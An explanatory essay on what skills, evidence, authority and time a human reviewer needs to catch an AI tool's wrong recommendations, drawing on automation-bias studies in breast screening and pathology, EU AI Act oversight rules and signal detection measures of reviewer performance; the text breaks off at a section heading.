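# What competence a human reviewer needs to challenge a model's recommendation

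## The reviewer's job and how it fails

In human review of model recommendations, software proposes an answer to a single case and a person decides whether that answer takes effect. Radiologists work this way when a program marks suspicious spots on a scan, loan officers when a program scores an applicant, and pilots when they supervise an autopilot. The software's output (a diagnosis, a credit decision, a course of action) is the *recommendation*. The person who accepts or rejects it is the *reviewer*, though laws often say "overseer", and the reviewer's decision to depart from it is an *override*. Regulators and employers count on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, and researchers have studied for decades whether people can.

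A breast screening study shows how review can fail. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included cases the tool got wrong, among them 14 cancers it missed. The median share of those 14 cancers that readers detected fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

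Some of that drop may come from a general reluctance to recall anyone in the second round. Every reader did the unaided round first, and in the second round they also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms the tool had wrongly marked. Still, the drop is large for experienced readers looking at images they had already seen.

### The steps of a challenge

Suppose one of those readers has one of the missed cancers on the screen. To challenge the recommendation, the reader has to:

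1. gather evidence apart from the model;
2. form a view from it;
3. notice that this view conflicts with the recommendation;
4. judge which of the two is more likely right;
5. override;
6. make the override stick.

To gather evidence, a reviewer has to search the image as if the software were not there, but readers seem to search slightly less when it is. On the missed cancers, the eye-tracker recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers blaming reduced search effort for the undetected lesions. Reduced effort is probably part of the cause, but a 6% drop in fixations looks too small to explain why the median reader, with the tool, missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone.

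Reviewers can look at less of an image and still be more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists over 150 examinations. With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%), spent longer looking at the lesions, and were more accurate overall. But following the AI's marks can improve accuracy on average and still cause errors when the marks are wrong, which is when review is needed.

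It is harder for reviewers to form their own view when the model's answer is already on the screen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a judge who sees a high reoffending score and then becomes selectively aware of whatever fits it. Hiding the score until the judge has reached a view may not be enough, because people can still abandon a correct view after seeing the model's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who gave six breast radiologists AI advice and secretly shifted 30% of it by one category on the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and dropped a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 when they saw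 it after their own reading. The two rates may not be directly comparable, since a reader who starts out wrong has no correct answer to drop. The experiment also doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because it involved only six readers at one hospital and far more errors than a real product would make.

Reviewers can't notice a conflict when nothing they have seen contradicts the model's output. If the model wrongly marks a healthy breast, the reader can at least look at the mark and disagree. But if the model leaves a lesion unmarked and the reader hasn't found it either, the reader has no finding that conflicts with the blank image. The same can happen with a loan file if the payslip that would show that a score is wrong is in a different system from the score.

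Suppose the reader does notice. Someone is wrong, and the reader has to work out who. Groups of experts can be good at this: in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the software on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. A lone reviewer doesn't get to take a vote, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) followed pathology experts who made their own estimate from a tissue sample and then saw the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched sides to agree with the software. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 threw away a correct judgement. (The paper puts automation bias at about 7%, which is 38 out of all 560. That count includes the many cases where the advice gave no occasion for such an error, so it does not contradict the one-in-three figures from Pesapane's experiment.)

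People can also rely on a model too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises work by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), which found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also neglected the overlap between the software's evidence and their own. Both use the same image, so a smudge that misleads one may well mislead the other, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

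The reader then has to act, and the action has to hold up under any further review. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial with nearly 55,000 women, a flag from any reader sent the mammogram to a consensus discussion. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the discussion led to a recall for 263 of the 1,858 women flagged by a single radiologist alone, so about six in seven of these flags did not lead to a recall. Most of those decisions may well have been right, since only 3.4% of the women recalled on such a flag turned out to have cancer. But a reviewer in that position needs to be able to defend an override successfully in the discussion that follows.

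### Names for the failures

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, as Taib's readers did with the unmarked cancers. They make a *commission error* when they act on a wrong recommendation.

The best-known demonstration of commission errors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3%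 and 45.5%. Readers never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so those gaps combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the numbers to practice, because the AI was simulated.

Experience helped in that experiment but didn't fully protect anyone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, it appeared to give very experienced readers full protection. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. The study had only nine readers, so this is weak evidence.

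*Complacency* is a failure to keep checking. For example, a radiologist on call who is answering the phone and supervising a trainee might stop opening the scans that a triage program has sorted as clear. This is complacency even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It leads to an omission error when one of the unopened scans has a bleed on it.

*Over-reliance* and *under-reliance* describe results, whatever their cause. Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations. A radiologist who adopts a wrong category from the software has over-relied on it, whether out of haste, deference or a misreading of the image. Under-reliance is rejecting right recommendations, and the Swedish trial probably contains some. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the consensus discussion recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, yet 22% of those recalled had cancer.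 The trial's researchers suspect that radiologists trusted a colleague's flag more than the software's, but they also allow that the AI may have picked up signs that are hard for a person to see. Only follow-up of the women sent home can show how many cancers the discussions dismissed.

A reviewer can fail in both directions in the same week, so telling someone to be more sceptical of the software can just swap one error for the other. (Measuring the two separately takes a hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and a false-alarm rate, the share of right ones.)

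### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had studied as separate problems. They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias looks more like a shortcut in decision-making, but they concluded that it also depends partly on similar attentional processes. They found both problems in novices and experts. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and in their reading of the evidence, neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

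It's understandable that reviewers check a reliable tool less closely. If the tool is wrong on one case in 200, a reviewer who checks every case thoroughly finds nothing to correct in 199 of them, and has other work waiting. A reviewer who checks nothing also sees nothing go wrong for weeks. Parasuraman and Manzey call the result "learned carelessness". Reviewers can therefore get worse at catching errors as the tool improves.

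Reviewers probably fail through deference as well as inattention. Pesapane's radiologists had already read the image correctly when they changed their answers, so at least some of them must have decided that the software was more reliable. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* said they changed some of their answers because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both causes, overlooking the cues to an error and regarding the automation as superior, and notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Reviewers who didn't look need time and a reason to look, while those who looked and then deferred need to know how good the software is on this sort of case, and how good they are themselves.

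### What competence leaves out

So far the reader has had every opportunity to object. Many reviewers don't. Sterz and colleagues, a group drawn from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, asked when oversight actually reduces risk, and arrived at four conditions. The reviewer needs:

- *causal power*: the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: enough knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it;
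- *self-control*: the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through;
- *fitting intentions*: the will to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests.

They deliberately left competence off the list. On their account, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. This makes a reviewer more likely to understand the situation, stay in control and use their powers well, but it can't give them a power they were never granted or the wish to use it.

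Authority is the clearest example. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, as when a stop button is broken or a workplace ignores the person's actions by default. A superb credit analyst whose objections go into a log that nobody opens has a pseudo-option, because the same loans would go out if a novice reviewed them or if nobody did.

A shortage of time is different because it can remove several conditions at once. With only a few seconds per case, the reviewer can't learn enough to object, and in extreme cases the chance to override passes before they can act. Milder time pressure may do harm that is harder to see. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experts gave up correct judgements at about the same rate with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further off when they had to hurry.

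A reviewer's motive is easy to undermine by accident. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both guard against unfair hiring recommendations and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Accountability should make reviewers more careful, but if only overrides require a report, a reviewer who is unsure how to justify an objection may keep quiet.

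On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome. So a reviewer with no real power to change a decision is not responsible for it, even if the job description says otherwise. Appointing such a reviewer gives the organisation someone to blame but makes no one safer. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees, but the weak point of their scheme is that it doesn't specify how much is enough. This makes it awkward to use when applying a law like the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

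### One recommendation or many

Many of a model's faults don't show up when a reviewer looks at a single case. If a screening tool starts missing twice as many cancers after a software update, each missed cancer looks just as it would have before. If a lending model turns down one group of applicants too often, each refusal may still have a plausible reason.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they arrive, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or how people use it. For example, a designer might watch for drift in the model's performance and eventually retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts, such as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to mandate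 retraining. The reviewer belongs to the real-time layer.

The layers need different information and different powers. For the real-time reviewer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cues are available, whether the person can detect them and interpret them correctly, whether the person is able to intervene, and whether the intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Someone watching for drift has to answer the same questions about aggregate data, where the cue might be a slow change in the share of scans the tool marks. An excellent reader of mammograms may not have that data or the statistical knowledge to interpret it. The person watching the aggregate data can't rescue today's patient, because their interventions mostly prevent future harm.

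One person can hold more than one of these roles. A radiologist might override a wrong output and also report a run of similar errors to whoever can suspend or retrain the tool. But institutions can't rely on the radiologist alone to notice problems. Hall quotes an editorial on the mammography experiment in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update. Clauser advises each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

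## What the reviewer must know and be allowed to do

An organisation that appoints a reviewer usually looks for experience in the field, which is easy to check from a job title or a licence. But the screening readers who missed the unmarked cancers had a median of 14 years' experience, so a specification for the role needs more in it. Five things belong there:

- skill in the subject;
- knowledge of where this particular model fails;
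- access to evidence that the model did not supply;
- accurate judgement of one's own ability;
- authority to override, with enough time to use it.

An organisation can select or train reviewers for skill, knowledge and self-judgement. It also has to give them the evidence, authority and time they need, and training cannot make up for a lack of these.

### Skill in the subject

A reviewer with enough skill can reach a sound answer without the model, and some tasks require that skill. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a system that looks for disease in MRI scans and one that scores mortgage applicants. It may take expertise in radiology to challenge the first and in finance to challenge the second.

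Skill does help when the model is wrong. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI suggested the wrong category. Moderately experienced radiologists were right 24.8% of the time, only five percentage points more than the inexperienced group. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most biased towards suggestions that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' scale, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Some of these differences may reflect skill at reading mammograms rather than resistance to the AI, since nobody read the images unaided.

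Even so, the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were within three percentage points of each other. A head of department who saw only the cases with correct suggestions would have concluded that a beginner could do the job as well as a veteran. Good results with a model that is usually right are therefore weak evidence that someone can review it.

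In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (*Radiology*, July 2026), readers overlooked many of the cancers that the tool missed, but they were better with the tool than alone at clearing healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked. They cleared 21% of these cases alone and 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On one normal mammogram, the tool placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that image when they worked alone, and two did with the tool.

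The low scores may have reassured the readers, or they may just have been less inclined to recall anyone the second time. The researchers concluded that people may dismiss a false mark but are less likely to catch a cancer that the tool misses, and they advised manufacturers to concentrate on reducing misses. This fits badly with Dratsch's results, in which readers followed many suggestions that were too high. The results may differ because a mark with a score prompts readers to look again at one spot, while a category gives them a finished answer.

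Experts don't always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested AI in place of the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI as if it came from a colleague. But the second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and overall accuracy was lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised too many false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. Experts can therefore be good sceptics in some arrangements and poor ones in others, and whoever appoints a reviewer can't tell from a CV which to expect.

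### Knowledge of where this model fails

A reviewer needs to know which cases the model gets wrong, and in which direction. Its overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the model is right on 90% of cases, the reviewer is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of cases, and the model is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, so a reviewer with nothing else to go on should usually defer to the model.

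Now suppose that on scans from an older machine the model is right only 60% of the time, while the reviewer is still right 80% of the time. The reviewer is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements over these scans, and should usually override the model. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but the model deserves less trust, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the older machine will defer to the model when they should object.

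(Real cases offer more than averages. A radiologist who can see a clear fracture line should override a model that reports no fracture, however good its record. The averages matter most when the image is ambiguous.)

A general warning that a system is unreliable is a poor substitute for knowing when it fails. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable. Someone who knows that a system is unreliable, but not when, has no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The same review describes a pathology assistant that improved performance overall but misled its users on hard cases, where they most want help.

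According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes proposed unsuitable chemotherapy, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients that its training had not covered well. The suppliers relied on oncologists to catch such errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers have used a score for the risk of severe partner violence, reportedly without enough training to interpret it, and have sometimes followed it uncritically.

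A reviewer should be able to answer at least these questions about the tool. Are its errors mostly misses or mostly false alarms? On which patients, applicants or conditions does it perform worst? What information does it never receive? What changed in the last update? The EDPS recommends that training include a sample of cases the system got wrong and instructions for dealing with the most common failures.

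### Evidence the model did not supply

A reviewer who sees only the model's output and the data behind it can catch bad reasoning but may miss bad data. A guideline from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), unintentionally illustrates this. It describes what could happen if a smart insulin pump with a faulty sensor proposed the wrong dose and no doctor checked it. Its remedy is for a doctor to validate each dose against the patient's blood values, as collected by the system. The doctor may well notice a wildly abnormal reading, but if the reading is wrong and plausible, the dose will look correct and the doctor will approve it. To catch the error, the doctor needs a reading from another source, such as a separate glucose meter.

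What counts as separate evidence depends on the work. A radiologist can examine the image directly, compare it with earlier scans and ask about symptoms. A loan officer is worse off, because nobody can look at an applicant and see whether they will repay. The EDPS says reviewers often lack a natural baseline for judging credit scores and assessments of job performance. A loan officer's evidence has to come from documents and conversations, such as a payslip or an explanation for three missed payments in 2023. An officer who can't open those documents or phone the applicant is mostly limited to judging whether the score seems reasonable.

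The reviewer's own first impression is also evidence, provided the model hasn't shaped it. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. The organisation can then also see how often reviewers abandon their initial decisions for the system's.

The case for giving reviewers separate evidence is based more on logic and examples than on experiments. Reviewers who have this evidence may not use it, as with Taib's readers, who had the whole mammogram in front of them. But without it, even a perfectly attentive reviewer can't catch this kind of error.

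### Judging one's own ability

When a reviewer and a model disagree, the reviewer needs to know their own accuracy as well as the model's. In the earlier example, the reviewer is right on 80% of cases and the model on 90%. If the reviewer believes their own accuracy is 95%, they will think they are right in about two-thirds of disagreements. In fact they are right in less than a third, and most of their overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time but puts the figure nearer 55% will make the opposite mistake and defer to the model even on the older machine's scans.

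People seem to be bad at judging their own performance when they work with AI, and knowing about AI may not help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, 2026) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than the population normally does, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings.

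The participants were solving puzzles with an assistant, whereas a reviewer in a hospital or a bank accepts or rejects finished recommendations in their own profession. The correlation also can't show that learning about AI made anyone's self-judgement worse, because confident people may just be more likely to learn about AI. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a certificate in AI literacy as evidence that its holder knows when to trust their own judgement.

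Reviewers probably need feedback to learn how reliable their own judgement is. A radiologist who learns six months later which of the patients they cleared had cancer can work out what kinds of mistakes they tend to make. A loan officer never learns whether the applicants they declined would have repaid, however long they stay in the job. Test cases with known answers may be the only way for the officer to find out which kinds of applicants they wrongly decline.

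### Authority and time

Authority means that the reviewer's decision takes effect and that they can make it without losing their standing or their job. Formal permission is only part of this. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. The rules left client advisors in charge, since they could override the category. But according to the EDPS, advisors had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

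Performance targets can undermine a reviewer's authority to challenge a recommendation, even when no rule forbids the challenge. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many sent them out without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume.

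Reviewers may also serve the organisation's interests without being told to. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. One system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. According to the EDPS's summary, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch discrimination probably has to tell them to, and accept that doing so will sometimes cost money.

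Fear can also discourage reviewers from challenging a recommendation. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation that later proves right has made a visible mistake, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the software. The EDPS argues that reviewers have real control only if they don't expect to suffer for overriding. A written rule that protects good-faith overrides would help, but reviewers will learn more from how the first colleague to make an expensive override is treated.

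The time a review needs depends on the case and on the tool. In the eye-tracking study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the tool showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Over 100 heavily marked cases, the extra nine seconds add up to 15 minutes. A manager who bases the daily quota on the quick cases therefore leaves the least spare time for the cases that need the most checking. This danger is greatest where the organisation bought the software to save time, since time spent on review reduces the saving.

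### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers most of these needs in general terms. It splits the duties between the *provider*, who develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act as it stood in July 2026, sets out the current wording. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

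- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

This rule is mainly about the product. A system needs an override button to comply, but it may comply even if nobody presses the button. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. The provider has to describe performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so a deployer may need to ask for those figures.

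Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's web page *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define any of these terms, and the next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14(5) also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under EU or national law, the requirement for a second person can be waived in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is considered disproportionate.

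The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks like the weakest item on the list. The clinicians in the chest X-ray research had a warning about their system but still followed its wrong advice. Awareness may be worth having, but an induction course could arguably meet this requirement with a slide on automation bias and change very little.

In July 2026 the EU amended Article 4 of the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 4 covers *AI literacy*, the general skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way. Since February 2025, it had required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to the recitals to *Regulation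 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on small firms.

The European Union's amendment postpones the standard for reviewers of high-risk systems but does not lower it, because it leaves Articles 14 and 26(2) as they were. The duties in those articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's main rule on the competence of a person who reviews credit scores.

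The duties will reach some reviewers later, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For medical devices, the Commission can limit Article 14, but not Article 26, where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Act affects aviation only indirectly, by making the Commission take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

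### What the regulators leave open

The most compact definition outside the Act is in California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The regulations count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A tool that only assists such a person falls outside the rules, so a business has a reason to claim that its reviewers meet the definition, whether or not they do.

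To guard against such claims, the EDPS suggests that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, organisations should presume the decision is automated and set up oversight accordingly. Its paper offers practical advice, not legal interpretation. It also covers working conditions more fully than the other texts, and recommends sufficient time, stable contracts, and regular external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system.

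AESIA's guideline, last revised in December 2025 and also non-binding, comes closest to a test. It proposes that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment. The deployer runs this mode before the system goes live and again as a training exercise, then analyses how people respond. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA also recommends an evaluation after training, with special attention whenever a new version of the system is introduced.

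The table compares the four texts. A dash means that the text has no clear requirement.

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act | EDPS | AESIA | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in the subject | "Necessary competence" | Expertise in the field where the task demands it | Training in the process the system supports | – |
| Knowledge of the model's failures | Understands its limitations | Trains on sample failures | Trains on the system's design; practises on forced errors | Can interpret the output |
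| Separate evidence | – | Access to relevant information; own decision first where time allows | – | Analyses other relevant information |
| Self-judgement | Awareness of automation bias | – | Forced errors test for overconfidence | – |
| Authority and time | Authority and support; no mention of time | Power to override without fear; sufficient time | Human makes the final decision | Authority to change the decision |

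None of these texts sets a pass mark. AESIA doesn't specify how many forced errors a reviewer should face, how subtle they should be, how many the reviewer must catch, or what should happen to someone who misses most of them. The EDPS doesn't specify how many minutes are enough. The texts also don't specify how many correct recommendations a reviewer may reject, which matters because someone could pass a test made up only of forced errors by rejecting everything.

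An agreement rate can't by itself show whether reviewers are exercising their own judgement. The EDPS questions whether police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, were really doing so, because an external audit found that they followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. But if the system was right 95% of the time, officers who caught every error would also have agreed with it in 95% of cases, and so would officers who overrode one case in 20 at random.

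There are good reasons not to set a single pass mark for every use of AI. As the EDPS points out, a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment as fraud annoys a customer, while a missed breast cancer can kill. A European standard on human oversight, still in development when AESIA revised its guideline, may provide more detail. For now, the guideline leaves each deployer to choose its own threshold and does not require it to choose one. A hospital could therefore run the forced-error exercise as AESIA recommends and still let doctors who missed most of the errors approve doses.

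## Testing whether a reviewer can tell right recommendations from wrong ones

Before a hospital sets a pass mark for its reviewers, it has to decide what to measure. It probably already knows how often they agree with the model, how often they override it and how accurate the final decisions are, and it may have asked how much they trust the system, but none of this shows whether a reviewer can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

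### What the usual figures miss

The agreement rate and the override rate add up to 100%, so they carry the same information. Neither depends on which recommendations the reviewer rejected, so the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement rate is weak evidence of whether they could tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 16 of them measured accuracy, which compares decisions with the truth. But most of a reviewer's accuracy comes from the model, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who accepts everything unread is 95% accurate, and so is one who catches 19 of the errors but wrongly overrides 19 right recommendations.

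Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but lowered its actual accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the first block the participants were right 81% of the time, which is less often than the AI. The AI made only one wrong recommendation in that block, so the participants' score is almost no evidence of how well they could catch errors.

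In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so accuracy equaled the hit rate, which was 58%. This figure still can't show whether people could tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because the block had no right recommendations for them to reject by mistake. The researchers had also paired each sound with the wrong picture in that block, so ordinary errors might give a different result.

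The participants' average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong, and only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that it had become less reliable. Ratings are also a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its advice more, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. Even a perfect trust rating would measure how readily a reviewer follows the model, not whether they can tell when to follow it.

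### Separating skill from readiness to override

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on how well they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones and how much doubt they need before they act. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring the two separately with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying decisions on uncertain evidence. They apply it to both inaccurate and unfair outputs, though someone must first choose the standard for what counts as unfair.

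In the theory, each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer sets a threshold of suspicion and overrides any recommendation above it. Overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and overriding a right one is a false alarm.

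A reviewer who lowers their threshold for challenging a recommendation catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, and raising the threshold reduces both. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, the reviewer must get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, by knowing more or checking more carefully.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong recommendations arouse and the average that right ones arouse. The basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated classifiers, assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The width (one standard deviation) is the unit of measurement. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

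d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60% and about −1.64 for 5%, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The second quantity, c, is the criterion, which is zero when the line is midway between the two averages, positive when the reviewer is reluctant to override and negative when the reviewer overrides readily.

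A reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones has a d′ of about 1.9 (0.25 + 1.64) and a criterion of about 0.7. A reviewer who overrides at random overrides wrong and right recommendations at the same rate, so their d′ is zero however often they override.

The criterion can change while d′ and accuracy stay the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ detectably between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was there. A "hit" in this study meant finding a theme, not overriding the AI, so the criterion measures readiness to report a theme. Knowledge of the task was associated with a higher d′ but had no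 effect on the criterion. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about radiologists, but they suggest that teaching people more about their subject may not change their readiness to override.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer with a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate can create more errors than they fix. If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the reviewer overrides 60% of the 50 wrong recommendations, which fixes 30 errors. They also override 5% of the 950 right ones, which creates 47.5 new errors and raises the total from 50 to 67.5.

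This happens because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review reduces the total only when

hit rate × error rate > false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate).

The hit rate therefore has to be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate if the model errs on 5% of cases, and more than 99 times if it errs on 1%. This reviewer's hit rate is only 12 times the false-alarm rate.

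The same person could help by overriding less. With d′ still at 1.9, the best criterion gives a hit rate of about 27% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. The reviewer then fixes about 14 errors and creates about 6, which leaves a total of about 42. So 25 of the original 67.5 errors came from a badly placed criterion, and asking the reviewer to override less often might remove them. Reducing the other 42 would take a better reviewer or a better model.

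A reviewer can prevent fewer errors when the model is more accurate. If the model is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer with the same d′ and the best possible criterion reduces the total number of errors from 10 to about 9.7, which would hardly justify paying the reviewer.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

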